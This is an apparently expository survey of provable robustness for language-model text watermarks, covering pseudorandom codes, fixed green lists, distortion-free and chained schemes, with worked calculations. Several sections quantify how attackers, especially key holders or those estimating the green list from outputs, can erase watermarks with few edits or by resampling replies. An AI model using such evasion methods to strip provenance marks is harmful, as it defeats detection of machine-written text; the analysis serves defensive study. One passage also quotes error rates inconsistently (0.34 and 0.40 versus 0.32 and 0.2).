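The shift does most of the work in the proof. It makes a single output uniformly random, so the output tells the attacker nothing about $H$, $G$ or the encoder's noise. The attacker's errors and the encoder's noise are therefore independent, and the share of wrong bits is about

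$$\eta(1-p) + (1-\eta)p,$$

which is below one half whenever $\eta$ and $p$ are. From the errors' point of view, each check is a fresh random choice of $t$ positions, so it holds noticeably more than half the time. A *Chernoff bound*, which limits how far a sum of many independent random events can stray from its average, then shows that the detector almost never misses.

A second output breaks this argument, so a user who asks a chatbot for several drafts is already outside the guarantee.

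### Errors chosen after seeing many outputs

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) argued in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that this gap affects everybody, since even honest users refine their prompts after reading the replies. Earlier definitions covered one text from one prompt, so they did not guarantee that a text assembled over a whole conversation would carry the watermark, even before anyone edited it. Cohen and colleagues also built a watermark that traces a text to the account that requested it, even if several users pool their outputs. Their construction needs an underlying watermark that survives attackers of this kind.

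An early version of their paper claimed that, for certain schemes, robustness against one output implies robustness against many. They withdrew that claim, so each scheme needed its own proof. Alrabiah and colleagues gave one for the sparse parity-check code.

Alrabiah and colleagues give the attacker the whole encoding key, $G$ and $z$. The attacker then submits encoder randomness, which fixes a codeword $c$, together with an altered string $x$. The attack succeeds if $x$ differs from $c$ in at most $\delta n$ positions and the detector finds nothing. Because the attacker also picks the encoder's noise, an encoder that flipped each bit independently would let the attacker choose a noise pattern that flips half the string. They therefore make the encoder flip exactly $\eta n$ bits, and cite a proof that LPN with this kind of noise is as hard as the usual version, up to polynomial factors.

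The attacker must also start from a real codeword. If the attacker only had to find two nearby strings that the detector classifies differently, every detector would fail, because each has a boundary and someone could choose a string on either side of it.

Under these rules, Alrabiah and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ below $\tfrac12$, some choice of parameters lets the zero-bit code withstand chosen errors in a share $\delta$ of its bits. They prove the same for every $\delta$ below $\tfrac14$ for a single-bit version, which carries a 0 or a 1. No code of either kind can exceed its limit. Flipping half the bits can erase a zero-bit codeword completely, and in a single-bit code some strings differ in only a quarter of their bits from each of two codewords with different messages.

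### How the proof works

The proof must rely on the attacker not knowing $H$, since an attacker who knows the checks needs to change only a vanishing fraction of the bits. It uses this assumption only once, at the beginning.

**The checks stay random given $G$.** The provider draws $H$ uniformly and then draws a random code among those that satisfy it. By Bayes' rule, every $H$ consistent with the code is equally likely given the code alone. (Strictly, this holds among matrices of the same rank, and Christ and Gunn had shown that almost all of them have full rank.) Let $P$ be the list of all checks on $t$ positions that the code satisfies. The $r$ secret checks are then a random sample from $P$. Drawing that sample after the attacker has submitted the errors changes nothing, so the proof fixes the errors first and then samples the checks.

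**The bias lemma.** What remains is to show that any error pattern with few enough errors passes well over half of $P$. The list is too large and irregular to analyse directly, so the lemma expresses it through the list $W$ of all $\binom{n}{t}$ checks on $t$ positions, satisfied or not. Write $\mathrm{bias}(Px)$ for the share of checks in $P$ that $x$ passes minus the share that it fails, and likewise for $W$. Then for every string $x$,

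$$\mathrm{bias}(Px) = \gamma \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{bias}\big(W(x \oplus c)\big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\binom{n}{t}\,2^{-d}}{|P|}.$$

All $2^d$ codewords pass a check that the code satisfies, and exactly half pass any other check. So if a pass counts as $+1$ and a fail as $-1$, the average over codewords is 1 for checks in $P$ and 0 for all others. Multiplying each term of a sum over $W$ by this average leaves only the terms for checks in $P$, and swapping the order of the two sums gives the formula.

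The identity can be checked on a small code. Suppose there are four positions, $t = 2$, and the codewords are 0000 and 1100. Of the six pairs of positions, the code satisfies only $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, so $\gamma = 6 \cdot \tfrac12 / 2 = \tfrac32$. The string 0000 passes both, so the left side is 1. On the right, 0000 passes all six pairs and contributes 1, while 1100 passes two and fails four and contributes $-\tfrac13$. Multiplying their sum by $\gamma$ gives $\tfrac32 \cdot \tfrac23 = 1$. For a large random code with small enough $d$, the list $P$ has almost exactly its expected size, so $\gamma$ is almost exactly 1.

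**From the lemma to $\mathrm{bias}(e)^t$.** Let $x$ be the error pattern $e$, which has a 1 wherever a bit is wrong. The codeword 0 contributes $\mathrm{bias}(We)$, the result of testing $e$ on $t$ random positions. These positions are distinct, but because $t$ is much smaller than $n$, they behave almost like independent draws, so this term is very nearly $\mathrm{bias}(e)^t$.

The other $2^d - 1$ terms could in principle cancel it. Alrabiah and colleagues require $t$ to be even, so that a power of a bias can never be negative. (With odd $t$, the string of all 1s would fail every check.) Because the positions are distinct, a term can still dip slightly below zero, but never below $-(2t^2/n)^{t/2}$. Positive terms only help the detector. All the unwanted terms together therefore subtract at most

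$$2^d \cdot \Big(\frac{2t^2}{n}\Big)^{t/2},$$

which becomes negligible as $n$ grows if $d$ is at most a constant factor below $\tfrac12\, t\log n$. With overwhelming probability over $G$, every error pattern $e$ whose error rate is a constant below one half then satisfies

$$\mathrm{bias}(Pe) \ge (1 - o(1)) \cdot \mathrm{bias}(e)^t,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero.

The secret checks are $r$ random draws from $P$, so $\mathrm{bias}(He)$ is close to $\mathrm{bias}(Pe)$, and hence at least about $\mathrm{bias}(e)^t$. For an attack budget of $\delta$, Alrabiah and colleagues set the encoder's noise to $\eta = \tfrac14 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$. Even if the noise and the attack never overlap, the total error rate is at most $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$, so its bias is at least $\tfrac12 - \delta$. They choose $t$ so that $(\tfrac12 - \delta)^t = 4r^{-1/4}$, which makes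 the expected share of failed checks about $\tfrac12 - 2r^{-1/4}$ or lower. By the Chernoff bound, the actual share reaches the detector's threshold of $\tfrac12 - r^{-1/4}$ with probability at most about $e^{-2\sqrt{r}}$.

### Which attackers the proof covers

No step of this proof limits the attacker's running time. The first step is an identity between probabilities, and the inequality for $\mathrm{bias}(Pe)$ holds for all suitable error patterns at once, however hard they are to find. The Chernoff bound concerns only the provider's random draw. The proof therefore also covers an attacker with unlimited computing power who has the encoding key, has seen any number of outputs and picks the encoder's randomness. This is why Alrabiah and colleagues can call the result unconditional, although their definition mentions only efficient attackers. They need the LPN assumption only to show that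 the codewords look random.

The same proof says nothing about an attacker who has the checks or who can query the detector. It also covers substitutions only.

The protection depends on $d$. In the earlier example, with about a million positions ($n = 2^{20}$) and $t = 20$, there are $2^{339}$ possible checks.

| Columns $d$ | Checks that hold by accident | Most that the unwanted terms can subtract | Position of an unbounded attacker who has $G$ |
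|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $2^{259}$ | $2^{-24}$ | Cannot tell which checks are secret, and the proof applies |
| 133 | $2^{206}$ | $2^{29}$ | Cannot tell which checks are secret, but the proof gives no guarantee |
| 1,024 | $2^{-685}$ | – | Every check that holds is a secret one |

The second row uses the paper's choice, $d = \tfrac13\, t\log n$. With a million positions, the bound is useless because it allows the unwanted terms to subtract $2^{29}$ from a bias that can't exceed 1. The choice works once $n$ is large enough. The last row uses $d = \sqrt{n}$, from the version that relies on planted XOR. There, an attacker with unlimited time can list all $2^{339}$ candidates, keep those that hold and recover the detection key. So the result for unbounded attackers holds only for the version with few columns, whose pseudorandomness rests on the stronger form of LPN. The version with many columns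 may well be robust against efficient attackers too, but this theorem does not prove it.

### What it is worth to find the noise

The 2024 proof and the adaptive proof treat the encoder's noise differently. Suppose the attacker flips a fraction $\delta = 0.3$ of the bits and the encoder flips $\eta = \tfrac14 - \tfrac{\delta}{2} = 0.1$. If the attacker's flips are independent of the encoder's, the fraction of bits flipped overall is $0.1 \cdot 0.7 + 0.9 \cdot 0.3 = 0.34$. An attacker who knows which bits the encoder flipped can avoid them and raise the fraction to 0.40.

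The drop from 0.32 to 0.2 matters because the bias of a check is this value raised to the power $t$. For $t = 3$, the bias falls from $0.32^3 \approx 0.033$ to $0.2^3 = 0.008$. With $r$ checks, the expected surplus of passes over failures is $r$ times the bias, while chance alone produces a surplus of about $\sqrt{r}$. The two are equal when $r$ is one over the square of the bias. Detection needs at least this many checks, and reliable detection needs a few dozen times as many.

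| $t$ | Bias at 0.34 | Bias at 0.40 | Checks needed at 0.34 | Checks needed at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.008 | about 930 | about 15,600 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0016 | about 9,100 | about 391,000 |
| 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | 8 billion | 95 trillion |

Each extra position in the checks multiplies the attacker's advantage by 2.56. The row for $t = 3$ is an illustration, since the theorem needs $t$ to be even and to grow with $n$. The proof also requires far more checks than this minimum. At $t = 4$ and a 30% budget, it needs about $4 \times 10^{13}$ checks and a codeword longer than that. The guarantee for "any rate below one half" is asymptotic in the codeword length.

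To find the noise in someone else's output, an attacker who has $G$ must recover $u$, which means solving LPN. With unlimited time, the attacker can try all $2^d$ values. If $G$ has few columns, an ordinary computer may be enough. At $d = 80$ and 10% noise, the attacker can pick 80 positions at random, hope that none is noisy, and solve 80 linear equations for $u$. All 80 are clean with probability $0.9^{80}$, or about one in 4,600, and a correct guess is easy to recognise because $Gu \oplus z$ then agrees with the output in 90% of positions. At a million positions, the two requirements on $d$ therefore conflict, because a $G$ with few enough columns for the proof to protect the checks does not hide the codewords from someone who has it. A provider can prevent this particular attack by keeping $G$ secret. The conflict disappears only as $n$ grows, since $0.9^d$ with $d$ proportional to $\log^2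 n$ eventually falls below one over any polynomial.

Christ and Gunn combine each codeword in a long response with its own secret string. For substitutions, the adaptive theorem should make this unnecessary. The earlier codewords depend on $G$ and $z$, but the theorem allows errors to depend on those in any way.

The total error rate must still stay under the same limit. For a token with one bit of entropy and a 17-bit label, embedding alone causes a 47% error rate. In the worst case, where no errors overlap, that leaves less than 3% for the encoder's noise and the attacker's errors combined.

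### Carrying one bit

A zero-bit code is enough for a watermark that only indicates whether text is marked. Codes for longer messages, and the stronger codes that withstand queries to the detector, are built from a single-bit code, which can carry a 0 or a 1. A zero-bit code can't be turned into a single-bit code just by letting "nothing found" stand for 0, because the zero-bit guarantee only prevents an attacker from turning a marked string into an unmarked one. A single-bit code must also prevent the reverse.

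Alrabiah and colleagues draw two independent pairs of keys, $(H_0, G_0)$ and $(H_1, G_1)$, and encode the message $m$ with $G_m$. The decoder runs both detectors and returns a bit only if exactly one fires. By the earlier proof, an attacker within the budget cannot stop the correct detector from firing, but might now make decoding fail by producing a string that makes both fire.

The two codes are random, so codewords from different codes differ in about half their positions. For a budget of 20%, the parameters set the encoder's noise to $\tfrac18 - \tfrac{\delta}{2} = 2.5\%$, so the altered string is within 22.5% of a codeword for the correct message and at least about 27.5% away from every codeword for the other. The bias is therefore at least 0.55 for the correct message and at most about 0.45 for the other. With $t = 20$, these become about $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$,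 and the designer places the threshold between them. At a budget of 25%, the two distances are equal, so no threshold separates the two messages.

This half of the proof is harder than the first. Showing that the correct detector fires only required that the unwanted terms in the bias lemma not be very negative, but showing that the wrong detector does not fire also requires that they not be very positive. Large positive terms come from codewords close to the altered string. Alrabiah and colleagues limit the number of such codewords with the Johnson bound, by which a code with widely spaced codewords has few of them near any given point. The encoder must also never choose $u = 0$, because the zero codeword belongs to both codes and an attacker who picks the encoder's randomness would choose it every time.

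### Deletions

The parity checks alone cannot handle deletions, which shift all the later bits. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by adding a second layer of encoding, which replaces each bit of the codeword with a block of $T$ random bits whose majority matches that bit. If the codeword looks random, so does the longer string. The decoder divides the damaged string into equal blocks and takes the majority of each.

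Each bit of the sparse parity-check codeword is encoded as the majority of a random block of $T$ bits. One value usually outnumbers the other by around $\sqrt{T}$, so scattered errors usually leave the majority unchanged. If 10% of the bits flip at random, the majority of a long block stays the same about 80% of the time, so the parity-check code faces 20% errors. Random deletions also shift the block boundaries, by around $\sqrt{kT}$ positions for a codeword of $k$ bits. This shift is small compared with a block only if $T$ is much larger than $k$, which makes the final string longer than $k^2$. A codeword of 1,000 bits therefore needs a string of more than a million. With blocks of this length, Christ and Gunn prove that the code tolerates random deletions at any constant rate below 1, combined with random flips at any constant rate below one half. For text, the proof also requires embedding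 errors to be independent and evenly spread.

The second layer offers almost no protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. The block boundaries are not secret, so anyone can compute each block's majority. With $T = 10{,}000$, the average lead is about 80 bits, and flipping 40 bits on the winning side removes it. An attacker who overturns a random half of the majorities changes about 0.2% of all bits and leaves the inner code with 50% errors. The attack needs no key, no second output and very little computation. The adaptive theorem does not help, because it protects the inner code only at error rates below 50%. Alrabiah and colleagues note that the known codes for deletions, including the 2024 code by Golowich and Moitra, all work by converting edits into substitutions, so better results on substitutions might carry over, but they did not pursue this.

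## Edit bounds that hold for any attacker, at a cost in text quality

The parity-check detector fails against an attacker who holds its key because one flipped bit can break several checks at once. A detector avoids this weakness if each edit can change its score only slightly. Attackers then need many edits to bring a high score below the threshold, regardless of what they know or can compute.

### A fixed green list

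Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, built perhaps the simplest scheme of this kind. The provider uses the key once, to pick a random share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the *green list*. At every step, the provider adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's scores for green tokens, which multiplies their probabilities by $e^\delta$ relative to the rest. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. If a text of $n$ tokens has $G$ green ones, it computes

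$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

and reports a watermark if $z$ exceeds a threshold.

In the earlier scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the previous token determines the green list, so substituting one token can change whether two tokens count as green. With a fixed list, it can change only one, so Zhao and colleagues prove twice the robustness. A fixed list also defeats the emoji attack, because deleting the emojis does not change which of the remaining words are green.

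Suppose an attacker turns the watermarked text $y$ into $u$ with $\eta$ substitutions, insertions and deletions, where $\eta < n$. Then

$$z_u \ \ge\ z_y - c\,\eta,$$

where $c$, the most that $z$ can fall per edit, is the larger of

$$\frac{2+\gamma}{2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2-\gamma}{2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)(n-\eta)}}.$$

The printed theorem is missing the factor $1/\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$ in both expressions, although the definition of $z$ requires it. At $\gamma = \tfrac12$ the factor is 2, and the bound is false without it.

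The proof uses no probability, only the fact that one edit changes the green count and the length by at most one each. Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker "arbitrary side-information and computational resources", and the guarantee holds for worst-case edits even if the attacker has the green list. The guarantee does assume that $z_y$ was high before the edits, which depends on the model's output having enough entropy.

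### What a secret list is worth

If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones has $z = 40/\sqrt{50} \approx 5.7$, above a detection threshold of $z = 4$. An attacker who knows the green list needs 12 substitutions to escape detection, which lower the green count to 128 and $z$ to 3.96. Without the missing factor, the theorem would put $z$ at 4.6 or more after 12 edits. The corrected theorem guarantees detection after any 9 edits, and a direct count shows that the text is still detected after 11.

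An attacker who does not know the list can only substitute blindly. A random token is green 70% of the time and its random replacement 50% of the time, so each substitution removes 0.2 green tokens on average, and it takes about 59 to reach the threshold. Insertions and deletions are less efficient:

| Type of edit | Edits needed if the attacker knows the list | Random edits needed on average |
|---|---|---|
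| Substitution | 12 | about 59 |
| Insertion | 21 | about 200 |
| Deletion | 28 | about 100 |

When half the vocabulary is green, $z$ equals $(2G-n)/\sqrt{n}$. Replacing a green token with a red one lowers the numerator by 2, while inserting a red token or deleting a green one lowers it by only 1.

The gap between 12 and 59 substitutions exists because the key is secret. Computing power matters only if it helps the attacker learn the green list, and an approximate list is nearly as useful as the exact one. If an attacker can classify each token correctly 80% of the time, replacing apparently green tokens with apparently red ones removes about 0.7 green tokens per substitution, so 17 substitutions are enough.

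Worst-case and average losses can also be calculated for other detectors. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) considers any score that adds up bounded contributions from each token. If an edit affects at most $R$ tokens and changes each contribution by at most $B$, then any $b$ edits lower the score by at most $bRB$. The paper also gives the expected loss from one random edit, $\tfrac12(2P_G - 1)R$, where $P_G$ is the chance that a token is green. For the fixed list, $R = B = 1$ and $P_G = 0.7$, so one edit lowers the score by at most 1, and a random edit lowers it by 0.2 on average, as above. If a scheme derives each list from the previous four tokens, $R$ is 5, so the certified number of edits drops to a fifth.

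An attacker must change a larger share of a longer text to evade detection. If 70% of the tokens are green, a 2,000-token text takes 311 informed substitutions, or 16% of its tokens, compared with 6% for a 200-token text. The share approaches 20% as the text grows.

An edit bound does not stop an attacker from choosing among several replies. If each token is green independently with probability 0.7, about one 200-token reply in 26 has 128 green tokens or fewer and so escapes detection without any edits. An attacker who knows the green list can keep asking until such a reply appears, but one without the list can't tell which reply it is. Cohen and colleagues pointed out this gap in single-reply guarantees.

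### What the fixed list gives up

Suppose a model would choose equally often between two synonyms, one green and one red. At $\delta = 2$, the strength that Zhao and colleagues use in most experiments, it picks the green one 88% of the time in every conversation, so the scheme is not undetectable. Zhao and colleagues instead prove that the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most $\delta^2/8$ per token, or 0.5 at this strength. This limit adds up to 100 over 200 tokens, so whole responses can differ a great deal from ordinary output. People may not mind the difference, since crowd workers rated 100 watermarked texts at 3.665 out of 5 on average and 100 ordinary ones at 3.660.

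The more serious problem is that an attacker can learn the green list from the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent 2,500 prompts to a watermarked LLaMA-13B model, collected 0.7 million tokens and marked as green every token at least as frequent there as in human writing. The attacker then replaced green words with red synonyms from a dictionary. The chance that a watermarked text scored higher than an unwatermarked one was 100% before the attack. It fell to between 93% and 94% when the attacker compared the outputs with general web text or human answers to the same prompts, and to 84% when the attacker had the true list.

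Zhao and colleagues conclude that evasion is difficult, partly because the attack made the text much worse. *Perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 45 to about 190. But the attack took synonyms from a dictionary, which ignores context, and a better tool would presumably do less damage. The attacker also had a poor baseline, because models and people use words at different frequencies even without a watermark. Someone with access to the unwatermarked model could estimate the list more accurately. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the list from time to time, but then the detector has to try every list used so far, which makes it more likely to flag unwatermarked text by mistake.

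False positives are harder to control with a fixed list. If the word "goal" is green, an unrelated text that repeats it 200 times consists entirely of green tokens. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for repetition, but it is too loose for short texts. For a 1% false positive rate on 200 distinct tokens, it requires a threshold of about 45, while the highest possible $z$ is 14. A threshold of 4, however, can be too low because repeated tokens make $z$ vary more. If ten common tokens appear eight times each and 120 others appear once, the standard deviation of $z$ is about 1.9 instead of 1, and roughly 2% of random lists would give the text a $z$ above 4. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 6 in their experiments and saw no false positives.

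### Preserving the distribution of one response

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the change per edit small without biasing the vocabulary, and it leaves the distribution of a single response unchanged. The key is a long sequence, and each element consists of a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and a random ordering of the vocabulary. To choose a token, the provider lays the token probabilities end to end in that order, as segments of a line of length 1, and takes the token whose segment contains $u$. Each segment is as long as its token's probability, so the choice follows the model's distribution.

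Anyone with the key can see that high values of $u$ tend to occur with tokens late in the ordering. The detector searches for the alignment of text and key where this correlation is strongest. To handle insertions and deletions, one version lets the alignment skip tokens or key elements, with a penalty for each skip, so a missing word does not misalign everything after it.

To vary the responses, the provider starts each one at a random point in the key, but eventually two responses use the same stretch. To make this unlikely for $T$ responses of $m$ tokens, the key must be much longer than $mT^2$. For a thousand responses of 200 tokens, the detector would have to search far more than 200 million elements. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 256 elements in most of their experiments. A key of that length allows at most 256 different answers to the same prompt, and a user would typically see a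 repeat after about 20. Golowich and Moitra's *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) calls distortion-freeness "significantly weaker" than undetectability.

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove robustness by comparing the real key with a fresh random one. After substitutions, the probability that the fresh key fits the text at least as well is at most

$$2L\,e^{-m\tilde\alpha^2/288},$$

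where $L$ is the key length and $m$ the text length. The quantity $\tilde\alpha$ averages $1-p$ over all positions, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token, and replaced tokens count as roughly zero. Without edits, the average was 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions.

The bound holds for any substitutions made by an oblivious attacker, who may have unlimited computing power but sees only the one response. It does not cover an attacker who has the key or has seen other responses that used the same part of the key.

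The bound also needs very long texts to be useful. With $L = 256$ and an average of 0.59, it falls to 1% only at about 9,000 tokens, and replacing half the tokens quadruples that length. The version for insertions and deletions is even weaker. For blocks of 1,000 tokens, it guarantees nothing unless there is less than about one edit per 2,600 tokens, and the tolerable edit rate shrinks as the blocks grow. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is loose. Both proofs also assume a new ordering for every key element, but the version they ran uses a single ordering throughout.

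Their experimental results look much better. The strongest variant uses a different sampling rule and has no edit theorem. At a 1% significance level, it reliably detected the watermark in 35 tokens of LLaMA-7B text after random edits to 40–50% of them. That result is an average over random edits. At the same level, it detected only about a quarter of Alpaca-7B responses, even without edits.

The worst-case rule from *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* yields a bound that the original proof does not contain. In the substitution version, each token contributes between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ to the score, so replacing one changes the score by at most $\tfrac12$. The watermark adds about $\alpha/12$ per token on average, where $\alpha$ is the value of $\tilde\alpha$ before any edits. In a long text, even an attacker with the key must therefore replace at least a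 share $\alpha/6$ of the tokens, or about 10% for LLaMA-7B and 5% for Alpaca-7B. A scheme can thus have an edit bound that holds against every attacker without changing the distribution of a single response. With this scheme, many responses taken together can still look different from unwatermarked text. Christ and colleagues avoid that too, but their scheme relies on an unproven conjecture.

### Later schemes and the attackers they allow

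Recent papers often describe their attackers more carefully, and many protect against less than the fixed list does. *GaussMark* (2025) proves that its test survives random, independent substitutions in up to a fixed share of the tokens, which is an average-case guarantee. *PURA* (2026) is a watermark that carries a message of several bits, and its guarantee covers two kinds of attacker. One edits without regard to how the watermark works, and the other knows the algorithm and can practise on open models and public watermarked text. Neither has the key, enough time to search for it, or any feedback from the detector. The guarantee also depends on enough of the aligned signal surviving the edits, so it does not by itself set an edit budget.

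*ChainMark* (Li-Chen and Kim, 2026) assumes a computationally bounded attacker with no access to the key, the model or the detector. A keyed hash function sorts the vocabulary into $S$ groups arranged in a cycle. At a fraction $\rho$ of positions, the provider forces the model to choose a token from the group that comes after the previous token's group. The detector counts how many pairs of neighbouring tokens follow the cycle. In unrelated text, about one pair in $S$ does.

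Li-Chen and Kim state that the watermark survives edits to 29.3% of the tokens, regardless of text length, $S$ or $\rho$. They assume that the attacker replaces each token independently with probability $\delta^*$, using tokens from random groups, so both tokens of a pair survive with probability $(1-\delta^*)^2$. The detection threshold in this analysis lies halfway between the expected scores of marked and unmarked text, so detection fails when half the signal is lost. Solving $(1-\delta^*)^2 = \tfrac12$ gives $\delta^* = 1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.293$. This result is also an average over random substitutions.

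An attacker with the key needs far fewer edits. In Li-Chen and Kim's main setting, with $S = 5$, $\rho = \tfrac12$ and 200 tokens, the analysis predicts that about 119 pairs follow the cycle, and the halfway threshold is about 80. One well-placed substitution breaks two pairs, so about 20 substitutions are enough, or 10% of the text instead of 29.3%. No edit can break more than two pairs, so the same count also gives a worst-case bound, though Li-Chen and Kim do not claim one.

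The watermark lowers text quality more than the green list does. Li-Chen and Kim put its divergence from the model's distribution at $\rho \ln S$ or more, which is 0.8 per token in this setting, compared with at most 0.5 for the green list at $\delta = 2$. The median perplexity of their text was 3.66, about twice that of two green-list schemes. But after random substitution of 20% of the tokens, their detector still flagged 99.9% of texts, compared with 55% and 51% for the green-list schemes. Li-Chen and Kim warn regulators not to assume that the watermark survives an attacker who can query the detector or who knows the groups.

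## Robustness against attackers who know the key, with undetectable text

The fixed green list survives an attacker who holds the key, but anyone who collects enough output can detect it. Christ and Gunn's sparse parity-check code produces codewords that look random, but an attacker with the key can erase them by flipping a vanishing share of the bits. In December 2025 Christ and colleagues posted a paper on a pseudorandom code meant to be undetectable without the key and to survive attackers who have it. They revised the paper in June 2026 and published it at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing.

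### What the attacker may do

Christ and colleagues call their requirement *strongly adaptive robustness*. The attacker is a function $\mathcal{E}$ that takes the secret key $sk$ and a codeword $x$ and returns a string within the edit budget. For every such function,

$$\Pr_{sk,\; x \leftarrow \mathsf{Encode}(sk)}\big[\mathsf{Decode}(sk,\, \mathcal{E}(sk, x)) = \text{false}\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

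The function $\mathcal{E}$ need not be efficiently computable. Because it has the key, it can run the decoder on each string within the budget until it finds one that the decoder misses. A code can therefore satisfy the definition only if such a string almost never exists.

The attacker does not control the random choices that the encoder makes while producing $x$. (Alrabiah and colleagues let their attacker make those choices but withheld the detection key.) For their edit-robust code, Christ and colleagues prove slightly more than the definition requires. For every key, the probability that the encoder produces a codeword that some attack within the budget can defeat is at most $e^{-n^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the length of the underlying code. If $n$ is large enough, an attacker who searches a million outputs for a weak one will almost certainly find none.

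### Hiding a code that already corrects errors

The simplest construction handles substitutions only. It starts from an ordinary linear code $C$ with a fast decoder that repairs any errors in up to a share $\delta$ of the $n$ positions. The provider hides this code as follows:

1. Draw a random reordering $\sigma$ of the positions, a random relabelling $\pi_i$ of the alphabet for each position $i$, and a random shift $o$. Together they form the secret key.
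2. To encode, pick a random codeword $c$ and scramble it by setting $\hat c_i = \pi_i(c_{\sigma(i)})$.
3. Replace each symbol with a random one with probability $\eta$, then add the shift.
4. To test a string, subtract the shift, undo the relabelling and the reordering, and run the ordinary decoder. Report a watermark if some codeword differs from the result in at most $\delta n$ positions.

Reordering and relabelling never change the number of positions in which two strings differ. An attacker who alters 100 symbols of the scrambled codeword has therefore altered 100 symbols of the original one, however cleverly they chose them. With $\eta = \delta/3$, the encoder's noise almost always affects fewer than $\tfrac{\delta}{2}n$ positions. If the attacker changes at most $\tfrac{\delta}{2}n$ more, the total stays within $\delta n$ and the decoder succeeds. (The lemma behind this result states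 a budget of only $\delta/3$, but the calculation supports the $\delta/2$ that the main proposition gives.)

Suppose the code has 1,024 bits, carries 32-bit messages and corrects any pattern of up to 204 errors (20%). The encoder replaces about one bit in 15 with a fresh random bit, and half of the replacements change nothing, so about 34 bits are wrong. An attacker who can change up to 10% of the bits adds at most 102 errors, for a total of about 136. This attacker could cause a miss only if the encoder made about three times as many errors, which has a probability below $10^{-19}$. That probability depends only on the encoder's coin flips, so it holds whatever the attacker knows or can compute, and it relies on no unproven conjecture.

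Soundness doesn't depend on a conjecture either, because the random shift turns any fixed string into a uniformly random one. In this example, only about one string in $2^{259}$ lies within 20% of a codeword.

The conjecture is needed only to hide the watermark, and it restricts which codes the provider may use. The *dual distance* of a linear code is the smallest number of positions whose symbols satisfy a fixed linear equation in every codeword. If it is $d$, then any $d-1$ positions of a random codeword hold independent random symbols. Christ and Gunn's code has a dual distance of only about $\log n$. Christ and colleagues require a dual distance of at least $n^c$ for some constant $c > 0$, so that a search through all equations takes more than $2^{n^c}$ steps.

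The paper also proves that a new approach was necessary. Suppose a codeword contains a random string $r$ and a bit $f(r)$, and that this bit still matches the value of $f$ on a noisy copy of $r$ noticeably more than half the time. Then $f$ must correlate with the parity of some set of $O(\log n)$ bits of $r$, and an observer can detect this correlation by testing every such set. The result applies to Christ and Gunn's code, Golowich and Moitra's code, and any other design in which a single bit carries a noise-tolerant signal. In a permuted code, no single bit carries such a signal, because the decoder uses the whole string at once.

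Some codes meet both requirements. One binary family corrects errors in almost a quarter of the bits and has a dual distance of roughly $n^{a}$, for any chosen $a$ below one half. Algebraic geometry codes over an alphabet of 25 symbols correct errors in an eighth of the positions and have a dual distance of about $n/4$.

### Writing each symbol next to its address

A single deletion still defeats this decoder. To survive edits, Christ and colleagues write each symbol together with its address.

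The underlying code is a *Reed–Solomon code*. Its message is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ over a finite field with $q$ elements, where $q$ is about $n$, and its codeword lists the polynomial's values at $n$ points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than $k$ points, so a modest number of correct values identifies the right one. The provider scrambles the codeword and adds noise as before, then draws $m$ random addresses. For each one, it writes the address and then the symbol at that address, both in binary. If an address comes up again, the provider writes a random symbol after it, because an identical pair would stand out. Each pair takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, and the concatenated pairs form the final codeword.

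With 16 addresses and 16 symbols, for example, the pair "address 6, symbol 13" becomes 0110 1101. If the attacker deletes an earlier bit, the pair moves one place to the left but stays intact, so a decoder that reads every run of eight consecutive bits will still find it.

The decoder works in three steps:

1. For every run of $2\log n$ consecutive bits, find all pairs whose binary form lies within a small edit distance of that run.
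2. Undo the scrambling for each of these pairs, and add the symbol to a list of candidates for its position.
3. Look for a polynomial whose values appear in many of the lists.

Most candidates are wrong. *List recovery* is the problem of finding the codewords that agree with enough of the lists anyway. If every list has at most $L$ entries, a known algorithm efficiently finds all polynomials that pass through at least $\sqrt{kLn}$ of them. With the parameters from the paper, the numbers for $n = 2^{20}$ are:

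| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the polynomial, $k$ | $n^{1/5}$ | 16 |
| Pairs written, $m$ | $4n^{4/5}$ | 262,144 |
| Bits in the codeword | $2m\log n$ | about 10.5 million |
| Longest list allowed, $L$ | $n^{2/5}$ | 256 |
| Lists that must contain the right symbol | $\sqrt{kLn} = n^{4/5}$ | 65,536 |

The decoder therefore needs about a quarter of the pairs. Even if every list were full, a given polynomial would pass through about 256 of the million lists by chance in an unrelated text, so false positives are extremely unlikely.

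Enough pairs survive if, for example, the attacker makes one edit per 400 bits. Wherever the edits fall, at most half of the pairs can receive more than twice the average number, so the rest contain edits in at most 0.5% of their bits. The decoder searches up to 1%, because a run of fixed length may also cut off or add bits at the end. Within 1% of a string of $2\log n$ bits there are at most about $n^{0.19}$ other strings, which is few enough to enumerate and keeps the lists below $n^{0.4}$ entries when $n$ is large. For about half of the pairs, the decoder therefore puts the right symbol on the right list. The encoder's noise and repeated addresses reduce this fraction a little, but it stays well over a quarter.

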